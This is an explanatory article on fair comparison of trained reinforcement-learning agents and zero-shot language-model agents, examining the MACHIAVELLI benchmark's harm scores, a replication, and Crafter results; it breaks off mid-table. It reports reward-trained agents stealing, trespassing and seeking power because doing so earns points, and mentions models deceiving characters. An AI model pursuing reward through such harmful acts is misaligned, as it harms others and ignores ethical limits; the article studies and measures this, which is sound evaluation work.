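# Fair comparison of trained reinforcement-learning agents and zero-shot language-model agents

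## What are a trained agent and a zero-shot agent?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that repeatedly receives a description of its situation, picks an action and receives the result. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent through practice. The agent starts with near-random actions, and over many attempts an algorithm adjusts it so that actions followed by high scores become more likely. A zero-shot agent needs no practice in the task. It uses a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict how text continues. The agent describes the situation to the model in words and prompts it for the next action.

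Some researchers use a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare the points both kinds of agent earn or the harm they do in the same games. For example, *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained a separate RL agent on each of ten text games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, for 50,000 steps per game, and compared these agents with a language model that had no practice in any of the games. The two kinds of agent differ both in design and in how much of the game they have already seen, and either difference could cause a gap between their scores. Separating the two effects requires some knowledge of how each kind of agent chooses its actions.

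### A game with two steps

A choice-based text game prints a scene and a list of things the player can do. In this example, the player has to cross a river on the last ferry of the day.

| Scene | Choice | Points | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dock | Buy a ticket with your last coins | 0 | The deck, without money |
| The dock | Take the ticket from a sleeping traveller's pocket | 0 | The deck, with money |
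| The deck, without money | Ask the cook for work | 4 | End |
| The deck, without money | Sleep until the far shore | 1 | End |
| The deck, with money | Join the card game | 10 | End |
| The deck, with money | Sleep until the far shore | 1 | End |

The game program is the *environment*. An *environment step* consists of one action by the agent and the environment's response. In this game, the response is some points and either a new scene or an ending. A *play*, usually called an "episode" in research papers, runs from the first scene to an ending. Every play of the ferry game lasts two steps. The *reward* is the number the environment returns after each step, which training is meant to increase. In this game, it equals the points. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, written as a probability for each available action in each scene.

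A policy that picks each choice with equal probability earns an average of 4 points per play. The best policy steals the ticket and earns 10. The scene text in this game contains all the information relevant to the choice. Many longer games leave some of it out, a difficulty researchers call partial observability.

### How a value-learning agent improves

One family of RL methods estimates what each choice is worth. The estimate Q(s, a) stands for the points that the agent can expect if it takes action a in scene s and plays on to the end, with later points counting a little less than immediate ones. Q-learning corrects these estimates from experience. He, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Natural Language Action Space*, give the update as:

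Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η × [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the scene that follows, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate among the choices available in s′. The discount factor γ sets how much later points count. The first two terms in the brackets form a slightly better-informed estimate than the old one, because they include a reward the agent has received. Subtracting the old estimate gives the error, and the learning rate η sets what fraction of that error each update corrects.

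Suppose that all six estimates in the ferry game start at 0, that γ is 0.9 (the value He and colleagues used) and that η is 0.5, which keeps the arithmetic easy. In its first play the agent happens to steal the ticket and join the card game. The theft earned nothing and led to a scene where every estimate was still 0, so its own estimate stays at 0. The card game earned 10 points and ended the play, so its estimate rises to 0 + 0.5 × (10 − 0) = 5. In the second play the agent steals the ticket again. The reward is still 0, but the best estimate on the deck is now 5:

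Q(dock, steal) ← 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0) = 2.25

The estimated value of stealing has risen even though stealing itself earned no points. If the agent goes on to try every choice many times, its estimates at the dock settle at 0.9 × 10 = 9 for stealing and 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 for buying. An agent that then takes the choice with the highest estimate steals in every play. The update uses only rewards and estimates of later rewards, so nothing in it represents the act as theft.

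If the agent always took the choice with the highest estimate during training, it would learn nothing about choices it had not tried. He and colleagues therefore made it choose at random but favour high estimates, with the probability of each choice proportional to e raised to the power αQ, where Q is the estimate and α is a constant. With α at 1 and estimates of 2.25 for stealing and 0 for buying, the agent would steal about 90% of the time.

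### DRRN and PPO

A table of estimates is enough for six choices, but a full-length game has too many combinations of scene and choice, and a table has no estimate for a choice with new wording. He and colleagues therefore replaced the table with the deep reinforcement relevance network (DRRN), a pair of neural networks. A neural network is a large formula whose output depends on adjustable numbers, its *weights*. One network converts the text of the scene into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for the text of each choice. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the estimate Q for that choice. Training stores past steps, draws random samples from the store, computes the Q-learning error for each and slightly adjusts the weights of both networks to reduce the error. In one scene from their experiments, people on a street look up in terror and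 flee. The trained network's estimate was 16.6 for "Look up" and −21.5 for ignoring the alarm and walking on.

On the larger of their two games, *Machine of Death*, the DRRN's average score rose from about −8, the level of random guessing, to 11.2 after roughly 4,000 plays. He and colleagues also asked eight people to play, who averaged −5.5 on their first attempts and 16.0 once they had gained experience. The trained network therefore scored far above people's first attempts but clearly below their experienced play, and practice was the only difference between the two human scores. The network had also learned more than the exact wording of the choices, since it still averaged 10.5 when two people reworded them, although the underlying game stayed the same.

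Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO) in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO adjusts the policy directly. Its network gives each action a probability, and the agent samples its action from those probabilities. Training alternates between playing and updating. The agent plays a batch of steps with its current policy, and the algorithm computes an *advantage* for each step, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than the policy's usual result from that situation. The algorithm then makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable, within a limit. With the limit at 20%, raising the probability of an action with a positive advantage from 0.50 brings no further gain in the training objective past 0.60. The limit is there because one batch is too little evidence to justify a large change. On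 seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without any, though a single task pulled the second average below zero. PPO learns a different quantity from the DRRN and uses fresh plays for every round, but both use plays to adjust a network's weights.

### What a prompted language model receives

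A language model also consists of weights set by training. In *pretraining*, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next word or word fragment across a huge collection of general text. This happens before anyone connects the model to the game, and the weights stay fixed during the game. Any information about the current situation therefore has to reach the model through its *context*, which is everything the model is shown when it chooses an action.

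The *harness* is the software around the model. At each step it writes the context, collects the model's answer and turns it into an action. For the ferry game, the context might contain an instruction to finish with the highest score, the text of the dock scene, the two choices, numbered 0 and 1, and a request to reply with only a number. If the model outputs 0, the harness sends "Buy a ticket with your last coins" to the game, receives the deck scene and writes the next context.

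Real harnesses vary a good deal from this pattern. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) told 34 models little more than to aim for a high score, reply with one short phrase such as "get lamp" and try the help command when stuck. *AgentOdyssey* (2026) required a structured reply in which the action exactly matched one of the listed options. Harnesses also differ in how much of the current session they show the model. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) included the complete history at every step, for up to 500 steps, whereas a baseline in *Learning to Play Like Humans* (2025) showed only the last ten turns.

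These details can matter more than the choice of model. *Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) tested language models on 37 small grid-world tasks, with scores scaled so that random play gets 0 and a strong hand-written solver gets 1. With the same weights, Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.023 when the harness required an immediate action and 0.228 when it required a few sentences of reasoning first. A score therefore describes a model together with its harness, and a report that names only the model is incomplete.

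The term *zero-shot* comes from a scale that *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) set out for the language model GPT-3. In the zero-shot setting, the model receives an instruction in plain language and no worked examples. One-shot adds a single example, and few-shot adds as many as fit in the model's context window, typically 10 to 100. None of these settings changes the model's weights, unlike fine-tuning, which usually uses thousands of examples or more. In games, a zero-shot agent is a language model prompted to act in an environment without training, examples or earlier plays there.

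Under that definition, a model can still gain knowledge of the game in two ways. Its pretraining data may include text about the game, such as a published walkthrough; Cui and colleagues consider such contamination likely for many of the models they tested. It may also gain information during play. Brown and colleagues use *in-context learning* to mean improvement from information in the context, without changes to the weights. They leave open whether the model then learns something new or recognises a pattern from pretraining. In a game, the record of the current play can serve the same purpose as examples in a prompt. If a door turns out to be locked at step 12, and the harness still shows that step at step 30, the model can take the locked door into account.

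### Two stores of experience

Trained and zero-shot agents differ in where they keep their experience of the game. A trained agent keeps it in its weights. Each past play helped to adjust them, and those adjustments affect every later choice, though the wording of the plays may be lost. A zero-shot agent has only its pretrained weights and whatever is in its context, which at the first step of a play is the instructions and the opening scene. Both kinds of agent receive some text before each action. A trained agent can also use pretraining, as did the DRRN that Mujtaba and colleagues trained, which encoded the choices with a pretrained language model, DeBERTa.

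Weights change slowly. The networks that He and colleagues trained, with a learning rate of 0.001, needed thousands of plays. A single line in the context can change the next action, but it has no effect once the harness drops it, and by default a new play starts with an empty history.

A harness can carry experience across that gap. Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Should EARN Their Credit*, kept a model's weights fixed and recorded its plays in an external memory, which started empty and supplied material for the prompt after the first play. Such an agent is zero-shot only in its first play. Fine-tuning can also put experience into a language model's weights. When Berseth fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on 250,000 example moves by the hand-written solvers, its score without a request for reasoning rose from 0.023 to 0.447, and asking for reasoning no longer helped. The same language model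 can therefore be the zero-shot agent in a comparison or, once fine-tuned, the trained agent.

At the ferry dock, a trained agent on its thousandth play estimates the value of stealing the ticket at about 9 points, because the card game has repeatedly given it 10. A zero-shot agent in the same scene has no information that the card game exists. If it buys a ticket, pretraining may have made theft an unlikely answer, or its context may not have indicated that theft would earn points. Its count of harmful acts is zero under either explanation.

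## What was unequal in the MACHIAVELLI benchmark's comparison?

The contrast at the ferry dock also occurs in a published experiment. Pan, Chan and colleagues introduced the MACHIAVELLI benchmark in *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (2023) to measure how much harm an agent does while it pursues a goal in a text game. They trained a DRRN on each game, prompted GPT-4 to play the same games without training it on them, and had a random agent play them. They concluded that the trained agent earned high rewards but behaved worse than the random agent, while the language-model agents earned higher rewards than the random agent and behaved better.

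The description of the benchmark's experiment below is based on a published critique and a replication. The critique is by a reader who set out to reproduce the benchmark and studied its paper and code. The replication, by Mujtaba and colleagues, appeared at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2026.

### How the benchmark counts harm

MACHIAVELLI consists of 134 choice-based text games with more than 572,000 scenes in total. In each game, an agent unlocks achievements by reaching particular scenes. Labels on the scenes and choices record what the player's character does to others. In one scene, the character stands over a wounded man. Snapping his neck is labeled 1 for killing and 1 for physical harm, while taking his water and leaving him alive is labeled 0 and 0.3.

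Accounts differ on who wrote the labels. *Porting MACHIAVELLI to Inspect* is a programmer's report on rebuilding the benchmark in 2026 for Inspect, an open-source framework for AI evaluations. According to the report, a language model wrote the labels, and its labels agreed well with a set written by people. Mujtaba and colleagues describe the labels they used as the combined annotations of a group of experts.

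The benchmark computes three totals from the labels for each play. In the formulas, Σ sums over all scenes c in the play, and square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise.

| Measure | Total for one play | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical violations | Σ [the agent commits a violation in c] | Lying, stealing, killing, spying and nine other kinds of act |
| Disutility | Σ [u(c) < 0], where u is the effect on others' well-being | Any scene in which the agent leaves others worse off |
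| Power | Σ (physical + money + well-being + social) | Physical force, wealth, and influence over others' well-being or social standing |

These totals are cruder than the words "harm" and "power" suggest. Disutility counts scenes, so a scene with a small unkindness adds as much as a scene with a massacre. Earning an honest wage would raise the power total because the character gains money. *Harm score* covers all three measures here.

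The raw totals depend heavily on the game, so the benchmark scales them to the random agent:

harm score = 100 × (agent's average total per play) ÷ (random agent's average total per play)

Mujtaba and colleagues estimated the random agent's average from 1,000 plays. In the ferry game, a random agent steals the ticket in half of its plays, an average of 0.5 thefts per play. The trained agent steals in every play, so its harm score for stealing is 200, or 200% of the random agent's average. An agent that always buys a ticket scores 0. Points are scaled differently, as a percentage of those available in the game.

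The totals are sums over a whole play, so an agent that plays longer has more chances to add to them. Phan and colleagues recommend dividing the total by the number of steps when plays vary in length.

### Hundreds of plays against none

Pan and colleagues trained the DRRN for 50,000 steps on each game and kept the checkpoint (the saved weights) with the highest training score. The critic put a typical play at about 100 steps, so the DRRN had played each game about 500 times before being tested on it, while the language model had never played any of them.

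The agent may have played each game many more times. The critic read the training code as running several copies of the game at once and applying the 50,000-step limit to each copy. A separate script sets the number of copies to 16. On that reading, the agent took 16 × 50,000 = 800,000 steps and played each game about 8,000 times.

The critic inferred this factor of 16 from the code and stated it with some doubt. Pan and colleagues do not appear to have replied in public. Other papers count steps in both ways, so 50,000 steps, given without explanation, could be the number for each parallel copy or the total for all copies. *ScienceWorld* (2022), a benchmark of science tasks in a text world, gives its training budget as 100,000 steps on each of 8 copies, or 800,000 in all. *Keep CALM and Explore* (2020) also trained a DRRN on 8 copies, but gives the total of one million steps.

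Depending on the reading, the agents could have been at quite different stages of learning. The DRRN built by He and colleagues needed roughly 4,000 plays on *Machine of Death*, although that was a different game and an earlier version of the network. The main point of the critique holds on either reading, since even 500 plays is far more practice than the zero-shot language-model agents had.

### One scene at a time

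The language-model agents could not learn much during a play either. Their harness showed them only the current scene, with no record of earlier ones. Pan and colleagues attributed this to the models' limited context windows. *Porting MACHIAVELLI to Inspect* confirms that the prompts contained no history. If the character made a promise in an early scene, the model would have that information later only if the later scene's text mentioned it.

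The prompt gave the language model some help. In the version that Mujtaba and colleagues reproduce, the model receives the game's title and summary, a description of the character, and a list of target achievements with their status. It must then pick the action that will most help to complete those achievements and maximise points. The DRRN received no written statement of its goals.

Like the language model, the DRRN chose each action using only the current scene and the available choices. But its weights stored what it had learned from playing the game, so the lack of history prevented only the language model from learning about the game.

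The programmer who rebuilt the benchmark also found that the program picks a choice at random when a model's reply contains no valid choice number, a detail apparently absent from the original paper. Such replies pull the model's scores towards 100. If one reply in five were invalid, a fifth of the model's choices would be random. How often GPT-4 gave invalid replies is unknown, and it may never have done so. Invalid replies are a practical risk with some models, however. Claude Haiku almost always began its reply by saying that it needed to think, even though the prompt asked only for a number.

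### Thirty games out of 134

Pan and colleagues reported their main scores for 30 of the 134 games, which they called the test set. They picked games in which agents trained to maximise reward did badly on the behavioural measures, so that points and harm rose together.

A test set normally consists of material that was not used in training. None of the 30 games was held out for the DRRN, since Pan and colleagues trained a DRRN on each game and then tested it on the same game. The critic's larger objection was that the choice of games depended on the result. The critic believed that Pan and colleagues had run the full experiment on all 134 games and then reported the 30 that fitted the description, but found no full account of the procedure, only a fixed list of titles in the code.

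A made-up example shows how much such a choice can matter. Suppose a trained agent's harm scores were spread evenly between 50 and 150 across the 134 games. Its average would be 100, as harmful as random play, but the 30 games with the highest scores would average about 139.

A selection like this is useful for other purposes. Researchers testing a method for reducing harm need games that reward harm, because an agent with nothing to gain from harm gives the method little to correct. The 30 games also work as a proper test set for some systems. Mujtaba and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise harmful choices in scenes from the benchmark's training games, then tested them on scenes from the test games, which the classifiers had not seen. The selection becomes a problem when someone treats the average over the 30 games as a fact about text games in general, or about reinforcement learning.

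### The replication

Mujtaba and colleagues repeated the comparison on ten of the 30 games. To save training time, they removed two games with more than 2,000 scenes. They also removed any game that lacked one of the ten most common kinds of violation, then chose the ten remaining games that best covered the different kinds. The replication therefore uses games with a lot of harm, from a set that Pan and colleagues had already chosen because harm and points were linked in it.

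They trained one DRRN per game for the same 50,000 steps and took the other training settings from the original paper and code, so the uncertainty about parallel copies may apply to these DRRNs too. They used Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023 with openly available weights, instead of GPT-4 to make the results easier to reproduce. They ran ten plays per agent and averaged the scores over the ten games.

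| Agent | Points | Achievements | Violations | Power | Disutility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.98 | 6.69 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained (DRRN) | 29.67 | 14.04 | 162.05 | 163.67 | 176.62 |
| Language model (Llama 2 7B) | 12.84 | 7.04 | 103.58 | 100.96 | 97.89 |

The trained agent earned about two and a half times as many points as the random agent and committed 62% more violations. The language model was close to the random agent in every column. Its share of the available points was less than one percentage point higher, so its low harm scores come from an agent that was barely making progress in the game. The table doesn't show how it would behave if it played well.

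The replication has the same unequal design, and its language model was already old when it was published. A weak model may explain the near-random result. Asking Llama 2 7B to reason about each action before choosing did not help, as it earned 11.92 points with a violation score of 100.33. Mujtaba and colleagues suggested that the prompt or the model's size might be the cause.

Later results make the model's age less likely to be the whole explanation. Inspect Evals' *MACHIAVELLI* reports results from June 2026 for three newer models on all 30 games, again with no history in the prompt. On a scale where the random agent gets 100, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 134 for achievements, Qwen3-4B 122 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 86. Their harm scores were all between 91 and 102. On the same scale, the trained agent in the replication would score about 210 for achievements, though on ten games instead of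 30. The programmer who rebuilt the benchmark ran each game only once per model, so small differences from 100 mean little. Still, Claude Sonnet 4.6 is far more capable than Llama 2 7B, and without practice or memory it too scored well below the trained agent.

### Which claims the inequality weakens

Unequal practice does not undermine the claim that the trained agent is more harmful than the random agent. The random agent, like the language-model agents, had no practice, but this claim is about how practising for reward changes an agent's behaviour. The comparison therefore needs a difference in training, and it would work as well with 8,000 plays as with 500.

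This claim also applies only to games that reward harm, and the replication's results vary widely between games. The trained agent's average harm score for trespassing was 197, with a standard deviation of 325 across the ten games. The standard error is therefore about 103 (325 divided by the square root of ten), which is more than the 97 points by which the average exceeds random play. Mujtaba and colleagues report such figures for 15 measures, and the trained agent's excess over random play is less than two standard errors on every one. This is a rough check, since ten games are few and the scores are probably skewed, but it suggests that a few games with very high scores account for much of the average. For trespassing, a spread that wide is possible only if the trained agent scored below the random agent in at least one game.

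The unequal conditions weaken the comparison between the trained agent and the language model most. The gap between 162.05 and 103.58 could come from training on reward, hundreds of plays of the same game, the language model's missing history, pretraining that made harmful choices less likely, or the language model's failure to make progress in the games. The experiment changed all of these together, so its results cannot show how much each contributed. They support the claim that, in these games, a DRRN with this much practice did more harm than this language model with this prompt, but not the broader claim that reinforcement-learning agents are more harmful than language models.

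Language models can also be compared with the random agent, which likewise had no training on the games. Pan and colleagues reported that their language-model agents improved on random play in both points and ethics. Llama 2 7B did not clearly show the same improvement, since it earned slightly more points than the random agent but also had slightly higher scores for violations and power. The newer models had violation scores of 92 to 95, a small improvement on random play if the difference holds up over repeated runs.

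The choice of games affects the claim that reward and ethics conflict, but unequal practice does not, because the claim does not depend on the language model. Pan and colleagues selected the 30 games because points and harm rose together in them, so finding that link again in the same games does not show how common it is. A fairer test compares trained agents that had the same practice and differ only in whether their training also discouraged harm. Both Pan and colleagues and Mujtaba and colleagues trained such agents.

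*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021) provides some evidence for the tension without using a trained agent or choosing games by outcome. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, two of whom later worked on MACHIAVELLI, labelled the harmful acts in 25 older text adventures. In human experts' walkthroughs, which took direct routes to a full score, 17.2% of the actions that earned reward were immoral. These games therefore sometimes reward harmful acts, although most of the rewarded actions were harmless. The figure would be more informative alongside the share of immoral acts among unrewarded actions.

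### The case for the benchmark

The best defence of MACHIAVELLI is that most of its uses do not require the trained agent and the language model to compete on equal terms. Its labels apply to any agent that plays the games, and every score is compared with the same random agent. The DRRN shows what can happen when an agent learns to maximise points and nothing in its training discourages harm, so it should be well trained. Restricting it to a single play would have made the comparison with GPT-4 more equal, but would have shown almost nothing about the effects of reward.

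*Porting MACHIAVELLI to Inspect* gives a different reason to keep using the benchmark. A new generation of models is usually at least as capable as the last but may well be less ethical, so evaluators have reason to repeat a test of behaviour with each release. These tests compare language models with one another, and all of them get the same prompt, see only the current scene and have no practice, so the DRRN's head start does not affect the result. The missing history still does, because a model that cannot remember its earlier choices has little chance of carrying out a plan that depends on them, whether harmful or not.

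## When is an unequal comparison still informative?

Unequal conditions prevented the MACHIAVELLI experiment from showing why the trained agent did more harm than the language model. An unequal comparison can still inform decisions that don't depend on knowing why. Suppose a game studio wants software that plays through its new games and finds faults. It can train an agent on each game or pay for a language model that starts without practice. A trial that denied the agent its training would not help the studio choose, because the studio would never use the agent untrained.

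The studio needs an *as-deployed comparison*, which compares whole systems as people would use them, differences included. In a *matched comparison*, the agents differ only in the factor the claim is about. If an as-deployed comparison shows that the trained agent finds more faults, the studio can conclude that this agent, with this much training, beats this model with this harness on games like these. It can't conclude that training caused the difference, or predict how the language model would do with a better memory.

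### Comparing systems as people use them

Researchers have had a similar debate about contests between people and machines. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) reviewed such contests from backgammon to StarCraft II and listed seven areas in which one side can have an unfair advantage: input, output, experience of the game, knowledge compiled by others, computing power, psychological states such as fatigue, and common sense. They argue that a completely fair contest would require a machine that was essentially a flesh-and-blood human. Comparing trained and zero-shot agents raises a milder form of this problem. Researchers cannot make the two equal by removing the language model's pretraining, because without it the model could not read the instructions.

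Canaan and colleagues still see value in unequal contests, partly because an advantage that is unfair in a game can be useful in real work. Critics of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, complained that it controlled many units at once with inhuman efficiency. One reply was that an agent meant to help solve real problems should exploit its strengths. By the same reasoning, the comparison should include cost, because a machine that outperforms a worker is a poor replacement if it costs several times as much.

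This defence only covers tests that resemble actual use. MACHIAVELLI's harness discards the history, and few people would choose it if they wanted a model to finish a long game. The benchmark's unequal comparison therefore did not test language models as they would be deployed.

### The argument from handicap

An unequal comparison can support a broader claim when the disadvantaged agent wins, because the disadvantage can't explain the win. A loss is less informative because the disadvantage may fully explain it, as when a chess player starts without a queen and loses.

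The observed gap D, the zero-shot agent's points minus the trained agent's, equals A + H, where A is the gap that equal conditions would have produced and H is the effect of the inequality. If the inequality only hurts the zero-shot agent, H is zero or negative, so A is at least as large as D. If the zero-shot agent wins (D above 0), it would therefore also have won under equal conditions. If it loses, A could be positive or negative.

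Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, provide results of both kinds. They gave GPT-4o screenshots from seven Atari games, without practice, and compared its points with published scores for Rainbow, an agent based on Q-learning, at three stages of training. Four of the games show the pattern:

| Game | GPT-4o, no practice | Rainbow, 250,000 steps | Rainbow, 2.5 million | Rainbow, 25 million |
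|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 21 | 8 | 32 | 32 |
| Gravitar | 500 | 64 | 199 | 2,405 |
| Solaris | 600 | 681 | 1,137 | 2,093 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 50 | 544 |

GPT-4o beat Rainbow in two of the seven games at the first stage, one at the second and none at the third. Its win in Gravitar shows that an agent can reach 500 points without 2.5 million steps of practice in the game. The win doesn't show that GPT-4o is better at working out an unfamiliar game, because its pretraining data may have included text about Gravitar. That possible advantage makes the sign of H uncertain for this broader claim.

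The loss in Montezuma's Revenge is harder to interpret because a score of 0 doesn't distinguish between an agent that doesn't know what to do and one that knows but can't do it. Sasso and colleagues observed that GPT-4o correctly identified the key as its goal but mistimed its movements.

Psychologists call this the difference between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates it with infants. They stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect it to fall. They still drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but this may only reflect poor motor control. Firestone recommends that researchers account for such constraints before concluding that a system lacks an ability. They can impose one system's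 limits on the other, or give each a version of the task that suits it.

A loss is informative when the loser had favourable conditions. Researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim because his vocal tract might have been all that prevented him from speaking. He still failed to master its grammar, which made it more likely that he lacked the competence. In another of Firestone's examples, people needed six examples to learn a task that involved judging whether two shapes were the same, while the best image-recognition network in the study was still no better than chance after a million. The argument from handicap applies here with the roles reversed, since people won with far less practice.

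One objection is that a defender can excuse any failure by naming another constraint. Firestone accepts that a more accommodating test might overturn either result, and claims only that each allowance leaves fewer alternative explanations. His distinction matters less to the game studio because he is asking whether two minds work alike, which he separates from the engineering goal of building a machine that works. If a fault-finding agent understands the game but can't time a jump, it will miss the faults beyond that jump.

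Allowances can also be too generous to one side. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Buckner warns against comparing machines with an inflated picture of human ability. Measuring human performance, as in the game Crafter, partly addresses this problem.

### SPRING and the game Crafter

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter as a test for trained agents. The player gathers food and materials in a randomly generated world, makes tools and tries to unlock 22 achievements, such as collecting a diamond. Agents see only a small image of their surroundings and inventory, and are limited to one million steps. Hafner also recorded 100 games by five human experts, who received instructions and several hours of practice. The experts collected a diamond in 12% of their games.

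Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play the game without any practice. Their harness, SPRING, first used a language model to extract notes on the game from the source text of Hafner's paper. At each step, it then prompted GPT-4 with nine linked questions, the last being which action to take. They compared the results of five trials with published results for trained agents.

| Player | Score (%) | Reward | Practice steps |
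|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 50.5 ± 6.8 | 14.3 ± 2.3 | Several hours |
| SPRING with GPT-4 | 27.3 ± 1.2 | 12.3 ± 0.7 | 0 |
| DreamerV3 | 14.5 ± 1.6 | 11.7 ± 1.9 | 1 million |
| PPO | 4.6 ± 0.3 | 4.2 ± 1.2 | 1 million |
| Random | 1.6 ± 0.0 | 2.1 ± 1.3 | 0 |

Wu and colleagues concluded that SPRING outperformed the best trained agents. Its score was 88% higher than DreamerV3's, but its reward was only 5% higher. That reward difference of 0.6 is about a third of the spread in DreamerV3's results, so the two agents earned roughly the same reward.

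The two measures differ in what they count. Reward is roughly the number of achievements unlocked per game. The score is a kind of geometric mean of the success rates for the individual achievements:

score = exp( average of ln(1 + sᵢ) ) − 1

Here sᵢ is the percentage of games in which the player unlocked achievement i. The formula favours unlocking a wider range of achievements. With just two achievements, a player with success rates of 90% and 0% scores 8.5, while a player with 50% and 10% scores 22.7, even though the first player unlocks more achievements per game.

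The score also puts trained agents at a disadvantage. Hafner computes their success rates over every game of training, including the early ones in which they play almost at random. If an agent never made a pickaxe in the first half of its games and always made one in the second half, its success rate would be 50%. SPRING has no learning phase to lower its average. The rewards Hafner reports cover only the last 100,000 steps, so they are a better guide to how well an agent plays after training.

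### Was reading the paper an advantage?

The lack of practice was a handicap for SPRING, but the paper supplied much of what practice teaches. It states, for example, that making an iron pickaxe requires wood, coal and iron, with a table and a furnace nearby. None of the three reward-trained agents in Hafner's experiments ever collected iron within a million steps. Wu and colleagues measured how much the notes mattered by changing what GPT-4 received:

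| What GPT-4 received | Reward |
|---|---|
| Full notes and nine linked questions | 12.3 ± 0.7 |
| The same, without the rule that a wooden pickaxe requires a table | 9.4 ± 1.8 |
| Only the requirements for each action, with the nine questions | 8.2 ± 0.2 |
| Full notes, but only the final question | 2.4 ± 1.3 |
| Nine questions without notes | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

Without the notes, GPT-4 earned less than the random agent. The questions, which people had written for this purpose, were almost as important. Trained agents also had to learn to interpret the image, whereas SPRING used a separate program that matched the screen against the game's pictures and listed nearby objects in words, with their distance and direction.

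*SmartPlay* (2023), a benchmark that reused the notes, points out that they omit how much wood a table requires and how much stone a furnace does. Even so, SPRING had the advantage in written knowledge and input, while the trained agents had the advantage of practice. H could be positive or negative, so the argument from handicap does not establish that GPT-4 is better at Crafter than trained agents in general. *Causal-aware Large Language Models* (2025), which presents a competing method, attributes SPRING's performance mainly to its prior knowledge of the rules.

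There is a reasonable case for letting SPRING read the paper. Anyone who used a language model for this game would give it the manual, and Hafner's human experts also had instructions. But the experts had practice too, and neither SPRING nor the trained agents had both instructions and practice. A comparison of ability would be fairer if every player had the same instructions and practice, although a standard trained agent cannot use written instructions.

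An unequal comparison can still show that something is possible, because one example is enough for that. SPRING shows that an agent that has never practised Crafter can play it about as well as DreamerV3 did, if it is given written rules, a text description of the screen and well-chosen questions.

The comparison soon became outdated as a measure of the agents as deployed. In *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL*, Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) trained agents for one million steps on a near-replica of Crafter. Their simpler agent trained in 15 minutes on one graphics processor and earned 55.5% of the maximum reward, or about 12.2 achievements, almost the same as SPRING. Their best agent reached about 14.8 achievements and a score of 27.9%. A single game with SPRING could cost up to $270 at 2023 prices.

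SPRING's result also depended on which version of GPT-4 it used. The language-model agent in *AgentKit* (2024) earned a reward similar to that of SPRING with GPT-4 but 80% higher than that of SPRING with GPT-4 Turbo. This implies that switching to GPT-4 Turbo cut SPRING's reward to roughly 7.

Researchers still use the 2023 figures. *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists SPRING's 27.3 and 12.3 among the results it compares with trained agents. *ZeroHero* (2026) has a more informative table for Crafter, with columns for each agent's input, size and training budget. The agents still differ, but readers can see the differences next to the results.

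### Does the argument work for harm?

The argument from handicap requires knowing which way the inequality biases the result. The direction is usually clear for scores because training tends to raise them, though Rainbow's score in the Atari game Private Eye fell from 503 to 125 between 250,000 and 2.5 million steps. It is less clear for harm, which training can increase or reduce.

In the ferry game, practice increases harm because the agent discovers that stealing a ticket leads to the card game. Suppose instead that the traveller always wakes up and has the thief thrown off the ferry with no points. An agent without practice might steal the ticket because it expects money to be useful, while a trained agent would learn to buy one. So a lack of practice reduces harm in the first game and increases it in the second. A researcher who doesn't know which kind of game the agents are playing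 doesn't know the sign of H, and can't tell from a higher or lower harm score what equal conditions would show.

Sometimes there is evidence about which way unequal practice biases a comparison. Pan and colleagues chose their 30 games because agents trained for reward (DRRNs) behaved badly in them, so practice probably increased harm in those games. If the language model had still done more harm than the trained agent, its lack of practice would probably not have explained the difference. It did less harm, which the difference in practice alone could explain, so the result reveals little about the two kinds of agent. The evidence that practice increases harm also comes from DRRNs, and practice might affect a language model differently.

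Claims about what a system can do are easier to support. If a language model without practice or memory deceives a character to get something it needs, that is evidence that it can do so even in poor conditions. If it deceives nobody, it might still do so with practice or a better memory. A test under these conditions can therefore reveal a danger but can't rule one out. The total harm score is weak evidence even of danger, because an agent that chooses at random scores 100 without pursuing any goal. An evaluator would have to check whether the harmful acts helped the agent towards its goal.

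A regulator who must approve one of two systems can still use an as-deployed comparison, which tests both under the conditions of their intended use. The regulator can prefer the system that does less harm without knowing why it does less. The finding applies only to the harness and training used in the test, so a developer who later adds memory to the approved system would need to test it again.

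## Which training budget should be matched?

To support a claim about two kinds of agent, researchers need a matched comparison, and the most obvious thing to match is practice. They can measure practice in steps, plays, computing time or money, among other units, but agents that are equal in one unit are usually unequal in the others. In the MACHIAVELLI experiment, the DRRN took at least 50,000 practice steps in each game and GPT-4 took none, but GPT-4 had learned from far more text. Giving both agents the same number of steps would not remove the difference in text.

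### Seven budgets

| Budget | What it measures | Which agent gains when the amounts are equal | Can it express pretraining? |
|---|---|---|---|
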